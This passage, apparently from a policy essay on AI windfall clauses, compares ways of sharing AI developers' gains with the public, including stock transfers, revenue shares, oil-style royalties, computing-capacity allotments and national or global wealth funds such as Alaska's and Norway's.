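Anthropic's co-founders have made a different kind of promise: according to chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), all of them have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Most of that wealth is presumably Anthropic stock, so a windfall for the company would lead to very large donations. But the pledges bind the founders as individuals. The company issues no new stock and owes nothing, and the pledges don't cover other investors' gains. The founders also choose the recipients, the same power that Larks worries about in the case of cash.

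### Votes

O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor stock without votes, for a legal reason. Delaware law requires directors who transfer control of a company to seek the best price they can get, and a board that gave control to a charity would have trouble showing that it had done so. A minority holding or non-voting stock avoids this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it also leaves control of advanced AI with whoever had it before. Their proposal is about who should benefit from AI, and they leave the question of who should control it for later work.

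Sanders wants the votes as much as the money. Under the bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's stock and place as many directors as it could on each company's board. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests, and other stockholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other stockholder to pass one.

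This is a lot of power over companies that the same government regulates. The conflict is already a concern because the second Trump administration has acquired holdings in 41 companies. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. Democrats in Congress have asked what stops these holdings from influencing permits and other official decisions. DeHaven expects them to investigate in 2027.

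Government decisions can be worth billions to an AI developer. Ziady reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI, limiting the release would have cost it money. If it had owned that stake but no stake in Anthropic, it would also have had a reason to be stricter with Anthropic.

Equal holdings in all the leading companies would remove most of a regulator's reason to favour one over another, but not its reason to go easy on the whole industry. Non-voting stock wouldn't remove that reason either, because an owner without votes still gains when the price goes up. A better solution is to keep the stock away from the regulator. An independent distributor that makes no rules for AI companies can own 5% of one without this conflict, and a government that wants control over particular decisions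 can get it without a share of the profits. The American government did this with U.S. Steel in 2025, when it took a "golden share", a special unit of stock that lets it veto certain decisions.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came close to compulsory stock issues in the 1970s. Swedish unions negotiated similar pay for similar work across the economy, so workers in the most profitable companies asked for less than their employers could afford, and the owners kept the difference. The union confederation LO asked one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner, to find a way for workers to share in this extra profit without pushing up wages.

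Meidner's plan, published in 1975, would have required larger companies to issue new stock each year worth 20% of their profits and give it to funds run by the unions. The companies would keep their cash and could invest it, which is also the advantage of using stock in a windfall clause. The funds would not sell the stock, so the fraction of each company they owned would keep growing. If a company's annual profits were 10% of the value of its stock, it would issue 2% more stock each year, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. With profits of 20%, it would take about 18 years.

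LO adopted the plan in 1976, and employers saw it as a slow takeover of Swedish business. The law that parliament passed in December 1983 kept little of the original plan. Companies paid cash, through a tax on high profits and a small levy on wages, and five regional funds used the money to buy stock on the open market. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and the payments were to end in 1990. Despite these limits, tens of thousands of people had marched against the funds in Stockholm that October. A centre-right government won the election of 1991, abolished the funds and used much of the money to set up research foundations.

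The funds ended because their opponents won an election and the weakened version had few enthusiastic defenders, not because they ran out of money. Once the funds bought their stock for cash like any other investor, they no longer gave workers much control, but people still associated them with the original plan, which would have given workers that control.

Sanders's bill would do at once what Meidner's plan would have done over decades, so it is likely to meet at least as much resistance. A windfall clause should provoke less, because the developer agrees to it and gives up nothing until it is extraordinarily rich. The Swedish case also suggests that the stock would be more secure with an independent distributor than in a public fund, because a later parliament can close a public fund with an ordinary law but would have to expropriate the distributor.

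### Letting everyone buy in

Bostrom's open global investment model would spread ownership through stock sales instead of gifts or compulsion. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people, charities and governments from all over the world could buy their stock. Holders from any one country might be limited to, say, 20% of the stock. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. It would presumably also have to rule out a compulsory transfer of half their stock.

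Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than it sounds, at least compared with an AI project owned by the American government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for the world's existing stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal, but slightly less so. He adds that governments around the world would tax stockholders' gains and spend some of the money on people who own no stock.

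The comparison leaves out what people pay. Citizens would be entitled to their stake in a national project, but stockholders have to buy theirs, and the price may already include much of the expected gain. People with no savings would gain very little from being allowed to invest. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have little influence under the model, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more, and suggests that governments and charities could buy stock on their behalf. The figure of 0.96 is also based on the assumption that a national project would share nothing with foreigners. If the American government gave even a modest part of the proceeds to people abroad, its project could come out ahead.

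The coefficient for ownership may also be a poor measure of control. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of stock that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per unit. If founders held 1% of the units in the top class and everyone else held the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says that votes, like profits, should ideally be widely spread, but the model does not guarantee this.

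A windfall clause that paid in stock would fit into this model quite easily. Bostrom hopes that organisations with a duty to benefit all of humanity will own a significant part of the company, and a distributor would be one of them. If the distributor held a fraction *f* of the company in equal parts for everyone alive, this would multiply the Gini coefficient of ownership by 1 − *f*. A holding of 5% would lower it from 0.91 to about 0.86. Lowering it to 0.5 would require a holding of about 45%, nearly as much as Sanders is asking for on behalf of Americans alone.

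## Claims on named revenue, assets or computing capacity

A stockholder can wait years for a dividend while the company spends everything on growth. The distributor could collect sooner if the developer promised part of something it already has, such as its sales, a patent or time on its computers. Companies have revenue long before they have profits, and an auditor can check a claim on revenue from the sales records without judging every cost. Some of these claims also remain in force when the asset is sold. When Blackbeard, a Texas oil company, bought the Waddell Ranch in 2019, it took the land subject to a royalty created in 1980, according to Permian Basin Royalty Trust's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

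In return, the distributor has to guess which revenue or property will still matter when a windfall comes.

### A percentage of revenue

Revenue is everything customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. The clause O'Keefe and colleagues propose applies to profit, so a developer with revenue of $100 billion and costs of $120 billion would owe nothing. If it had promised 2% of its revenue instead, it would owe $2 billion.

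| Revenue | Costs | 2% of revenue | 10% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $120 billion | $2 billion | nothing |
| $100 billion | $90 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| $4,000 billion | $2,000 billion | $80 billion | $200 billion |

The developer in the last row has a true windfall. With GWP at $100 trillion, it would owe $209 billion under the 2020 brackets, more than twice what it would owe under the revenue share. Raising the revenue share to 5% would close most of the gap, but the developer in the first row would then owe $5 billion in a year when it was already losing $20 billion.

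A revenue share that starts immediately is not strictly a windfall clause, and directors would find it harder to defend because the cost is certain. A threshold would solve both problems but remove the early payments. If the share applied only to revenue above 0.1% of GWP, or about $128 billion in 2026, the developer in the first row would owe nothing.

### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

Microsoft, which has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, has the largest revenue share in the AI industry. Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, gives the rate as 20%.

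For years, Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI had publicly defined as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it early because of one impressive model. Altman added a footnote to his essay *Three Observations* (2025) to explain that using the term there did not change the Microsoft contract.

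The companies then changed the terms twice in six months. Microsoft's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) announced that the revenue share would last until an expert panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI test. OpenAI will now pay the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, according to Microsoft's *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them.

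The announcement did not give the size of the cap. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* takes its figure from The Information, a technology news site. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that OpenAI will save $97 billion through 2030, which implies uncapped payments of $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion.

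A windfall clause should not copy these terms, though they may suit an early investor. The 2025 terms would have ended the payments at AGI, when a windfall becomes most likely, and the 2026 terms end them at the cap, however much OpenAI goes on to earn. The only feature worth copying is the switch from a disputed technical milestone to a date and a sum of money, which anyone can check.

The renegotiations also show how easily two parties can rewrite a contract when both agree. Microsoft could afford to accept a cap because the 27% of OpenAI's stock it received in 2025 gives it back part of whatever OpenAI saves. A distributor with only a revenue share would get nothing back, so its founding documents should bar it from accepting a cap without outside approval, for example from a court.

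Only someone who can see the books can easily audit a revenue share. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, found that Microsoft's annual report combines the revenue share with its other income from OpenAI, so stockholders can't tell how much the share brings in. A distributor acting for the public would need the right to inspect the developer's accounts and should be required to publish what it receives.

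### Gross royalties and net profits in oil and gas

Oil investors have long held claims on both revenue and profit, and Pearson (2008) explains the difference in *Use of Net Profits Interests in Financing Oil and Gas Transactions*. An overriding royalty gives its holder a fraction of the oil and gas produced, free of the costs of finding and producing it, while a net profits interest gives a fraction of what remains after costs. There is no generally accepted way to calculate net profits, so the contract has to list which costs are deducted.

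The operator, the company that runs the wells, usually keeps a running account. Suppose a field sells $10 million of oil a month and costs $4 million a month to run. An investor with a 75% net profits interest receives $4.5 million. The next month the operator drills a new well for $30 million, which puts the account $24 million in deficit. The operator carries the deficit forward, and if sales and running costs stay the same, the investor receives nothing for five months, including the month of drilling. An investor with a 10% gross royalty would have received $1 million every month.

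Pearson's list of customary charges includes drilling, repairs, taxes, insurance and lost lawsuits. The parties usually leave out interest on the operator's debts and almost always bargain hard over the operator's overheads.

The Permian Basin Royalty Trust, which passes oil income on to investors, shows how much the deductions matter. It holds a 75% interest in the Waddell Ranch after production costs. The ranch contributed nothing to the trust's May 2026 payment because costs had exceeded sales (Permian Basin Royalty Trust, 2026). The trust also has a 95% interest in a group of Texas royalties, whose owners don't pay to run the wells. Those royalties brought in about $1.19 million, and the trust received $998,283 as its share after $137,000 in taxes and expenses.

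A deficit has lasted longer at the San Juan Basin Royalty Trust, which paid its investors nothing for November 2026. Its share of the accumulated deficit had grown to $9.7 million, according to EconoTimes' *San Juan Basin Royalty Trust Reports No November Distribution* (2026). The operator, Hilcorp, decides how much to spend. In February, the trust announced that Hilcorp planned $14.0 million of capital projects for 2026, up from $8.3 million spent in 2025 (San Juan Basin Royalty Trust, 2026). The investors carry most of the cost of projects they did not choose, though they may eventually benefit because some of the spending should produce more gas later.

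Operators and investors also fight over what counts as a cost. Permian Basin Royalty Trust's *Plaintiffs Second Amended Petition* (2025) accused Blackbeard of using the wrong overhead rate and charging the trust for office administrators and engineers. Blackbeard agreed to pay $9 million to settle the case, according to Permian Basin Royalty Trust's *Blackbeard Lawsuit* (2025).

Smaller underpayments are worth pursuing only if the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. Sidley's *Energy Update* (2026) describes a Texas case over a gross royalty in which the unpaid interest came to less than $18,000. Under a state law on late royalties, the oil company also had to pay more than $300,000 in the owner's legal fees. A windfall clause could include a similar term on legal fees.

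An AI developer that trains a larger model every year is like an operator that keeps drilling new wells. Each model may earn back its cost, but by then the developer has spent more on the next one. One advantage of the 2020 brackets over a net profits interest, for the distributor, is that a loss in one year does not reduce what the developer owes in later years.

### Uses with thin margins

A royalty on gross revenue can make an operator close an oil well too early. A well that sells $100,000 of oil a month and costs $85,000 to run earns the operator $15,000. A 20% royalty takes $20,000, so the operator loses $5,000 a month and will shut the well down, even though the oil is worth more than it costs to produce.

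A revenue share affects AI services in the same way. If a tutoring service for schools costs $90 per pupil to run and sells for $100, a developer that owes 20% of revenue loses $10 on each pupil. It would have to charge $112.50 to break even, and some schools would drop out. At a rate of 2%, it keeps $8 of its $10 margin and the service stays profitable. So the objection is much stronger against a share like Microsoft's than against a low one, though even 2% would rule out services that only just cover their costs.

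The clause could exempt low-margin sales, but the developer would then have to calculate the cost of each sale, which would revive the disputes over overheads. It could instead exempt easily identified customers, such as public schools or buyers in the poorest countries, but some commercial buyers would then route their purchases through them. A more promising approach is to keep the rate low and credit the payments towards a larger share of profits later. The distributor would have an early income, and the developer would still pay most of the money when it could afford to.

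### Retired products and relabelled revenue

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since 2023, when a promise of 2% of that model's sales might have looked generous. The obvious fix is to extend the claim to every successor product. Oil investors ask for a similar term, a right in any lease renewal, because an overriding royalty normally ends with the lease it is attached to. An operator can let the lease lapse, sign a new one for the same land and leave the royalty owner with nothing, which lawyers call a washout. However, Terrell (1993), in *Overriding Royalties and Like Interests*, notes that under a narrow reading a new lease does not count as a renewal.

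The same argument would arise over AI products. A newer chatbot is clearly a successor to an older one, but the windfall may well come from something that probably isn't, such as a drug designed by a model the chatbot's developer never sold.

A developer can also keep a product but attribute its income to something else. Suppose a package of office software and an AI assistant sells for $30 a month, and each sells separately for $20. The developer might attribute only $1 of the package price to the assistant. A clause can prevent this by dividing the package price in proportion to the separate prices, which gives $15 to each. That rule fails when the developer doesn't sell the assistant separately, or lists it at a low price that nobody pays.

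A claim on revenue also needs a rule for sales through partners. After OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft said in a joint statement with OpenAI that its revenue share had always included income from OpenAI's deals with other cloud providers. A clause that counted only cash receipts would also miss payments made in stock. According to Elon Musk Podcast's *OpenAI trades tokens for startup equity*, Altman offered every company in a class of start-ups $2 million of AI use in return for stock.

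The broadest solution is to claim a percentage of all revenue earned by the developer and its subsidiaries. This removes most arguments about labels and successors, and it works well for a company that does little except AI. But Alphabet would have to hand over part of its advertising revenue, and Microsoft part of its income from ordinary office software, so they would be much less likely to sign.

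### Licences, patents and liens

A right in an asset can let the distributor do something other than collect a fee. A licence, for example, lets its holder use someone else's invention or software. Microsoft has a licence for OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Under the 2025 terms, as listed by Windows Central, Microsoft had rights to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the code needed to run them, but not to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

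With a similar licence, a distributor could run the models itself and offer them to clinics or schools at cost. It would have to rent data centres, which might cost far more than the licence was worth. It would also need rights to future models and permission to supply the public. Selling access for profit would be difficult because the developer could undercut its prices.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, or charge them for permission to use it. It usually expires 20 years after the application. If every AI company needed the same patented technique, a half share of the fees could be extremely valuable. But developers keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them, and a rival that finds a different method doesn't have to pay any fees.

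A lien gives a creditor the right to have a particular property sold if the debtor does not pay. It produces no income, so it is useful only as security for another promise. Suppose a developer owes the distributor $50 billion, secured by a first lien on data centres that sell for $30 billion. The distributor collects the $30 billion ahead of other creditors and has to compete with them for the remaining $20 billion. The banks that financed the data centres would normally want the first lien, and the chips inside lose value quickly. Still, a lien on part of the property may be a reasonable addition to a promise of cash.

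### Allotments of computing capacity

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Everyone would get a slice of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to his remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot notes that he gave no further detail. *Three Observations* briefly mentions a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth.

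By July 2025 the idea also covered other companies. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* reports that Altman suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity, measured in tokens, equally among all people. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers use to measure and bill a model's work. People could use, sell or pool their tokens. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes a figure of one trillion tokens per person.

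A student could spend an allotment of computing capacity on tutoring, and a farmers' cooperative could pool its members' tokens to study a crop disease. Someone without electricity would have to sell. If most people sold, the scheme would amount to a cash payment with extra administration, and buyers would expect to pay less than the developer charges. Altman prefers computing capacity to cash because he wants people to own part of what AI produces. A Slashdot commenter saw another motive, comparing the developer's enthusiasm for a guaranteed market to the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that buy food.

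A single developer's allotment would be too small for anyone to live on. If the developer sold $100 billion of AI output a year and set aside another $10 billion worth to divide among everyone alive, each person would get $1.25 worth a year. A city of a million people could pool $1.25 million worth, which might pay for a useful project.

A fixed number of tokens is a poor thing to promise because token prices are falling. *Three Observations* puts the fall in the cost of a given level of AI at about tenfold a year. At that rate, tokens worth $1,000 today would sell for about $1 in three years. They could still be used to do the same work, but selling them would no longer buy much food. In an extreme case, each person would be promised a trillion tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, each allotment would be worth $1 million, and supplying everyone would cost more than 60 times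 GWP. After four tenfold price cuts, the total would be an affordable $800 billion, but each allotment would sell for only $100.

The developer could instead promise a fraction of its capacity. If its capacity grew tenfold while the price fell tenfold, the allotment would keep its value. If capacity grew only fivefold for the same fall in price, the value would halve, and it could fall much further if customers moved to a rival. Altman told a summit that AI could become more expensive if capacity runs short, according to dev.ua. In that case, people with an allotment would be better protected than people with cash.

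The clause could also fix the value of the tokens, say at $100 per person each year at current prices. But the developer sets those prices, so it could double them on paper and hand over half as many tokens. To prevent this, the clause would have to use a price from an independent resale market, and then the developer might as well pay everyone $100 in cash.

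## A share of the AI sector or the whole economy

A single developer's promise of cash, stock, revenue or computing capacity is worth little if the gains from AI go to someone else, as they may well do. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* puts the value of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on, at about $5 trillion, nearly six times OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion. Owners of land with a good power supply could also do well, and so could hospitals, banks and shipping companies that use AI to cut their costs.

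O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their clause for a future in which a few developers earn most of the money, though they note that economists disagree about how concentrated the AI industry will become. If a model that is good at law stays bad at medicine, for instance, each industry might get its own monopoly, and none might be large enough to reach 1% of GWP. A fund that owned a little of everything would receive part of the profits in all these cases. A developer could not avoid paying by moving its profits to another company, because the fund would own part of that company too.

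### One windfall, two outcomes

Suppose GWP is $100 trillion and AI adds $2 trillion a year to the world's profits, or 2% of GWP. In case A, one developer earns all of it by selling AI services for $4 trillion that cost $2 trillion to provide. In case B, rivals with equally good models force the developer to sell the same services at cost. Its revenue falls to $2 trillion, its profit falls to zero, and its customers' profits rise by the $2 trillion they save. In both cases, the world's companies make a total profit of $10 trillion, including the gains from AI, and pay all of it out to their stockholders.

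| The distributor holds | Yearly income in case A | Yearly income in case B |
|---|---|---|
| A promise of cash under the 2020 brackets | $209 billion | nothing |
| 5% of the developer's stock | $100 billion | nothing |
| 2% of the developer's revenue | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% of every company in the world | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| A whole-economy fund that cost as much as the 5% of stock | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |

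The strongest argument for a wide claim is that workers who lose their jobs to AI are out of work whether the developer keeps the gains or sells at cost. The cash clause and the stock help them only if the developer keeps the gains. The revenue claim would still be owed if the developer sold at cost, but the developer would have no profit from which to pay the $40 billion. It would have to raise its prices and would then lose customers to any rival that had made no such promise.

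However, the fund with 1% of every company would have received $80 billion without AI, and it would have been very expensive to set up. The last row corrects for this. Before the windfall, 5% of a developer valued at $850 billion costs $42.5 billion. If the world's companies earn $8 trillion at that point and are worth 20 times their profits, their total value is $160 trillion, and $42.5 billion buys about 0.027% of them. For the same starting cost, the developer's stock pays nearly 38 times as much in case A. So a wide claim would make much difference to unemployment only if it were very large.

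Even a fund that owned part of every company could miss the gains. If the customers in case B also competed with one another, they would pass their savings on to the public through lower prices, and no company's profits would rise. Those lower prices would do little for people with no income. Gains could also go to landowners. The American fund that People's Policy Project (2018) proposed would hold bonds and real estate as well as stock, so it would capture some of the landowners' gains.

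### Four proposed funds

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a Sovereign Automation Fund as an alternative to their own windfall clause. A government or nonprofit would acquire stock in AI companies and hold it for a large group of people, perhaps everyone alive. Members would receive dividends and a vote on how the fund used its stock, and they could not sell or give away the vote. The fund would spread both money and control of AI.

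It would also start immediately. Companies would get used to it before a windfall approached, but they would bear the cost even if no windfall came. Directors would probably fight any attempt to buy a large number of votes. Many can use a "poison pill", which lets other stockholders buy new stock at a discount once an unwelcome buyer's stake passes a threshold, often 10% to 15%. Alphabet's ownership structure makes it impossible to buy meaningful control. A government could compel companies to hand over stock, but an American court might order it to pay compensation.

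O'Keefe and colleagues add that competition authorities might object to one owner with large stakes in several rivals. The objection would be reasonable, since a fund that owned only AI companies would earn more if those companies stopped competing on price. A whole-economy fund would gain less from this, because it would also own shares in businesses that paid the higher prices.

The Public Wealth Fund in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper would extend beyond the AI sector. According to the main passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying AI", and pay the returns directly to citizens. The adopting firms are the ones that gain in case B, and if nearly every company adopts AI, the fund would have a claim on most of the economy. OpenAI leaves the hard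 part, working out where the first money would come from, to policymakers and AI companies. It describes its ideas as early and exploratory in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose giving each citizen an individual account in a large wealth fund. They argue that a basic income doesn't change who owns capital, and by 2024 the richest 10% of Americans owned 93% of the country's stock. If capital earns more than the economy grows, those owners will keep getting richer relative to everyone else. The difference from basic income is somewhat overstated, because people can save part of an income and a government has to fund the accounts. But half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, so without public money many accounts would stay nearly empty.

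Several of Berggruen and Gardels's examples depend on wages. Australia's retirement savings system has built up nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country's annual output, largely from compulsory contributions linked to jobs. If AI replaced many of those jobs, the contributions would shrink when people most needed them. Berggruen and Gardels therefore consider a tax on revenue from business that depends on the public's data, such as targeted advertising. A 1% tax of this kind in California would have raised $434 million on 2021 figures, or about $11 per Californian. They expect it would raise much more now, but it would need to raise hundreds of times as much to replace a wage.

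O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up the Windfall Trust, their trust for everyone alive, as several separate trusts in different countries, so that if one government seized its trust, the developer could send the money to the others. A trust could also offer to buy the developer or some of its assets, which would return part of the money to investors.

Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* proposes giving everyone born on Earth a share in a common fund but paying the poorest first, to create a minimum income for everyone. This order matters a lot when the sums are small. The $209 billion from case A would give eight billion people $26 each, or the poorest tenth of them $261 each.

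In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* now describes the Windfall Trust as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. According to Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the trust has published a catalogue of policy proposals and wants to help individual countries write preparedness plans. This work may be more useful for now than an empty fund, but a developer that signed a windfall clause today would still need to find an organization to distribute the money.

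### How to promise what other people own

A developer can't give away shares in companies it doesn't own. If it promised cash equal to 1% of those companies' value, it would owe $100 billion in case B, where it earned nothing. A wide claim therefore has to come from a tax, from promises by many companies, or from selling a narrow claim and investing the proceeds more widely.

Only a tax, such as Altman's proposed annual levy in stock, can cover companies that would refuse to sign a windfall clause. But a government can tax only within its jurisdiction, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the companies with windfalls to be in rich countries, so most of the revenue would probably stay in those countries.

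A country without a leading developer can still charge for things that AI companies need. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a British fund that would collect the proper price for scarce resources such as grid connections, plus royalties or stock where public data helped create a commercial product. The fund would also collect a tax on exceptional monopoly profits. In case B, that tax would raise nothing from developers, but the grid charges would still bring in money.

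Promises by many companies don't require a new law. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth around $800 billion. Including Nvidia would protect the fund if chip makers did better than developers, but the fund would still have no stake in most of the companies that gain in case B. Each company also has a reason to wait for the others to sign. The promises could be written to take effect only once companies with, say, three-quarters of the sector's value had joined. No company would then bear the cost alone, and a small one could not block the agreement by staying out.

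Anthropic committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund in October 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund could receive another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. As with the windfall function, a more successful company would contribute more. But the board would decide whether to add the extra stock, the plan needed stockholders' approval, and the fund would be a wholly owned company rather than an independent distributor. An outside body with an enforceable contract would have a much firmer claim.

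In the third approach, the developer gives the distributor something it does own, 5% of its stock, and the distributor sells the stock to buy small holdings in thousands of companies. If the distributor sells before the windfall, it will have a small income in either case, as the last row of the table shows. If it waits, the stock will be worth about $2 trillion in case A, at 20 times profits, which is enough to buy 1% of every company in the world, but it may be worthless in case B.

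The distributor could sell a tenth of its original holding each year, which would reduce the risk of selling at a bad time and avoid pushing down the price with one huge sale. But it still would not know which developer to back. It would probably do best to hold stock in as many developers as possible and sell gradually once a windfall arrives.

The distributor also has to decide whether to spend the proceeds or invest them. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* describes Altman's 5% plan as a fund that would run down. If it started with $800 billion of stock, sold a tenth of the original shares each year and prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then be empty. A permanent fund of the same size that spent 5% a year would pay out only $40 billion in its first year, or about $120 per American, but could continue indefinitely.

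Hill and Menke prefer the permanent kind. They point to Norway, whose oil fund holds about $2.2 trillion and now contributes more to the national budget than oil does. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed stock, making it the closest existing thing to a claim on the whole economy.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Drillers discovered oil on state land in northern Alaska in 1968, and the state quickly spent its first large payments, as Earth4All recounts. In 1976, 66% of voters approved a constitutional amendment to save part of the later income, according to The Democracy Collaborative's *Social Wealth Funds*. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund, which may invest this capital but not spend it.

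A royalty on Alaskan oil is a specific claim, and each year the state exchanges part of it for a portfolio of stocks, bonds and property held by its Permanent Fund. Oil production in northern Alaska has fallen by about three-quarters since its peak in 1988, but the fund has kept growing. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund started with a deposit of $734,000, earned 12.42% in its latest financial year and now holds $91.9 billion, about $125,000 per resident.

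Alaskans have received a yearly dividend since 1982, and it had averaged $1,159 by 2018, according to City, University of London. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. The governor cut the payment by about half in 2016, and the state supreme court upheld the cut in 2017.

Alaska's legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000. Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive it along with $200 in energy relief, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The total of about $720 million is less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state. The state gets about two-thirds of the revenue it can spend freely from the fund.

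Spending the rest on public services may be sensible, but a developer that wants its gift to go to individuals should write the payments, as well as the contributions, into a document that is hard to change. Canada's national pension fund is one model. The Hoover Institution explains that the fund's governing law can change only with broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

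### Should people be able to sell their share?

Alaskans can't sell a share of their fund, and they lose the dividend if they move away. In 1992, by contrast, Russia offered every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for stock in state companies or sell for cash. Inflation was above 2,000% that year, many families were desperate for money, and few people had any idea what the companies were worth. Vouchers sold for roughly $4 to $20. Even at $20, the roughly 144 million vouchers people collected were worth less than $3 billion in total, a tiny price for a large part of Russian industry.

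Dealers and company managers bought many of the vouchers and used them to build large holdings. But the free sale of vouchers was only part of the reason Russian ownership became so concentrated. The rules also let managers and workers buy a majority of many companies on special terms. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which banks lent the state money and ended up with its oil and metals companies.

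Czechoslovakia barred people from selling their vouchers, but they still lost out. In 1992 adults could buy a book of points for about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's pay, and use the points to bid for shares. They could also hand the points to private investment funds, which collected about 70% of them in the first round. One of the largest funds, run by Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times their money. Over the next few years, managers of many Czech funds and companies moved valuable assets into their own businesses, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling". Each small investor had too little at stake to stop them.

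Before a windfall, a claim on AI profits would look almost worthless to most holders, much like a Russian privatization voucher, while a few well-informed buyers would recognize its value. That is a good reason to ban sales, at least until the windfall arrives. The ban would hurt some holders, since someone with a serious illness may need money now much more than dividends later, and nobody will lend against a share that the lender can't take.

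A reasonable compromise is to ban people from selling their share but let them spend the income as they like, as the People's Policy Project design does. They could perhaps also be allowed an advance on the next year's payment. The Czech experience suggests that the fund would also need outside auditors and a body able to sue its managers, because millions of small owners are unlikely to check the accounts or sue themselves.

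American policy is moving towards individual accounts whose holdings people can eventually sell. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which invest $1,000 apiece for young American children in the stock of 500 large companies and block withdrawals until the children turn 18. Elon Musk wants companies to give stock directly to the public and has promised every American child one share of SpaceX, worth about $146 when he announced it, according to The National. An individual account is harder for a politician to raid unnoticed than a common fund. But a single company's stock has all the risks of a narrow claim, and an 18-year-old who expects little from it has good reason to sell.

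### One country or everyone

A fund's beneficiaries can be chosen separately from the range of assets it owns. Norway's fund owns assets all over the world but serves a single country, and a global trust could own stock in just one developer. However, governments that set up funds with public money usually want their own citizens to benefit.

Most of the recent proposals are national. OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States, though The Decoder notes that it calls for ultimately global solutions. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund for Malaysians, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026), but the government has not explained who would pay for it. Malaysia can't tax the worldwide profits of American developers. It could charge companies that build data centres there, or buy foreign stock at the market price,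 as Norway does. Poor countries without oil money or data centres could do neither.

If a fund had $100 billion a year to distribute, it could pay each American about $290 or everyone in the world about $12.50. The smaller payment might do more good in total, since a few dollars can buy several days' food in the poorest countries. But it would cost more to deliver. A national fund can use existing tax and benefit records, while a global fund would have to reach people without bank accounts or birth certificates, sometimes under governments that would try to take the money.

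Equal Right's *The Global Commons Fund* proposes an international fund that would pay a basic income out of carbon revenues, but nobody has yet run such a scheme worldwide. A global distributor could begin in a few poor countries with reliable mobile payments and expand as its income grew. It should invest the shares of people it can't yet reach and hold that money for them. Otherwise, those with the least access to banks and official documents would lose their shares to people who were easier to pay.

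## What theories of distributive justice imply about form

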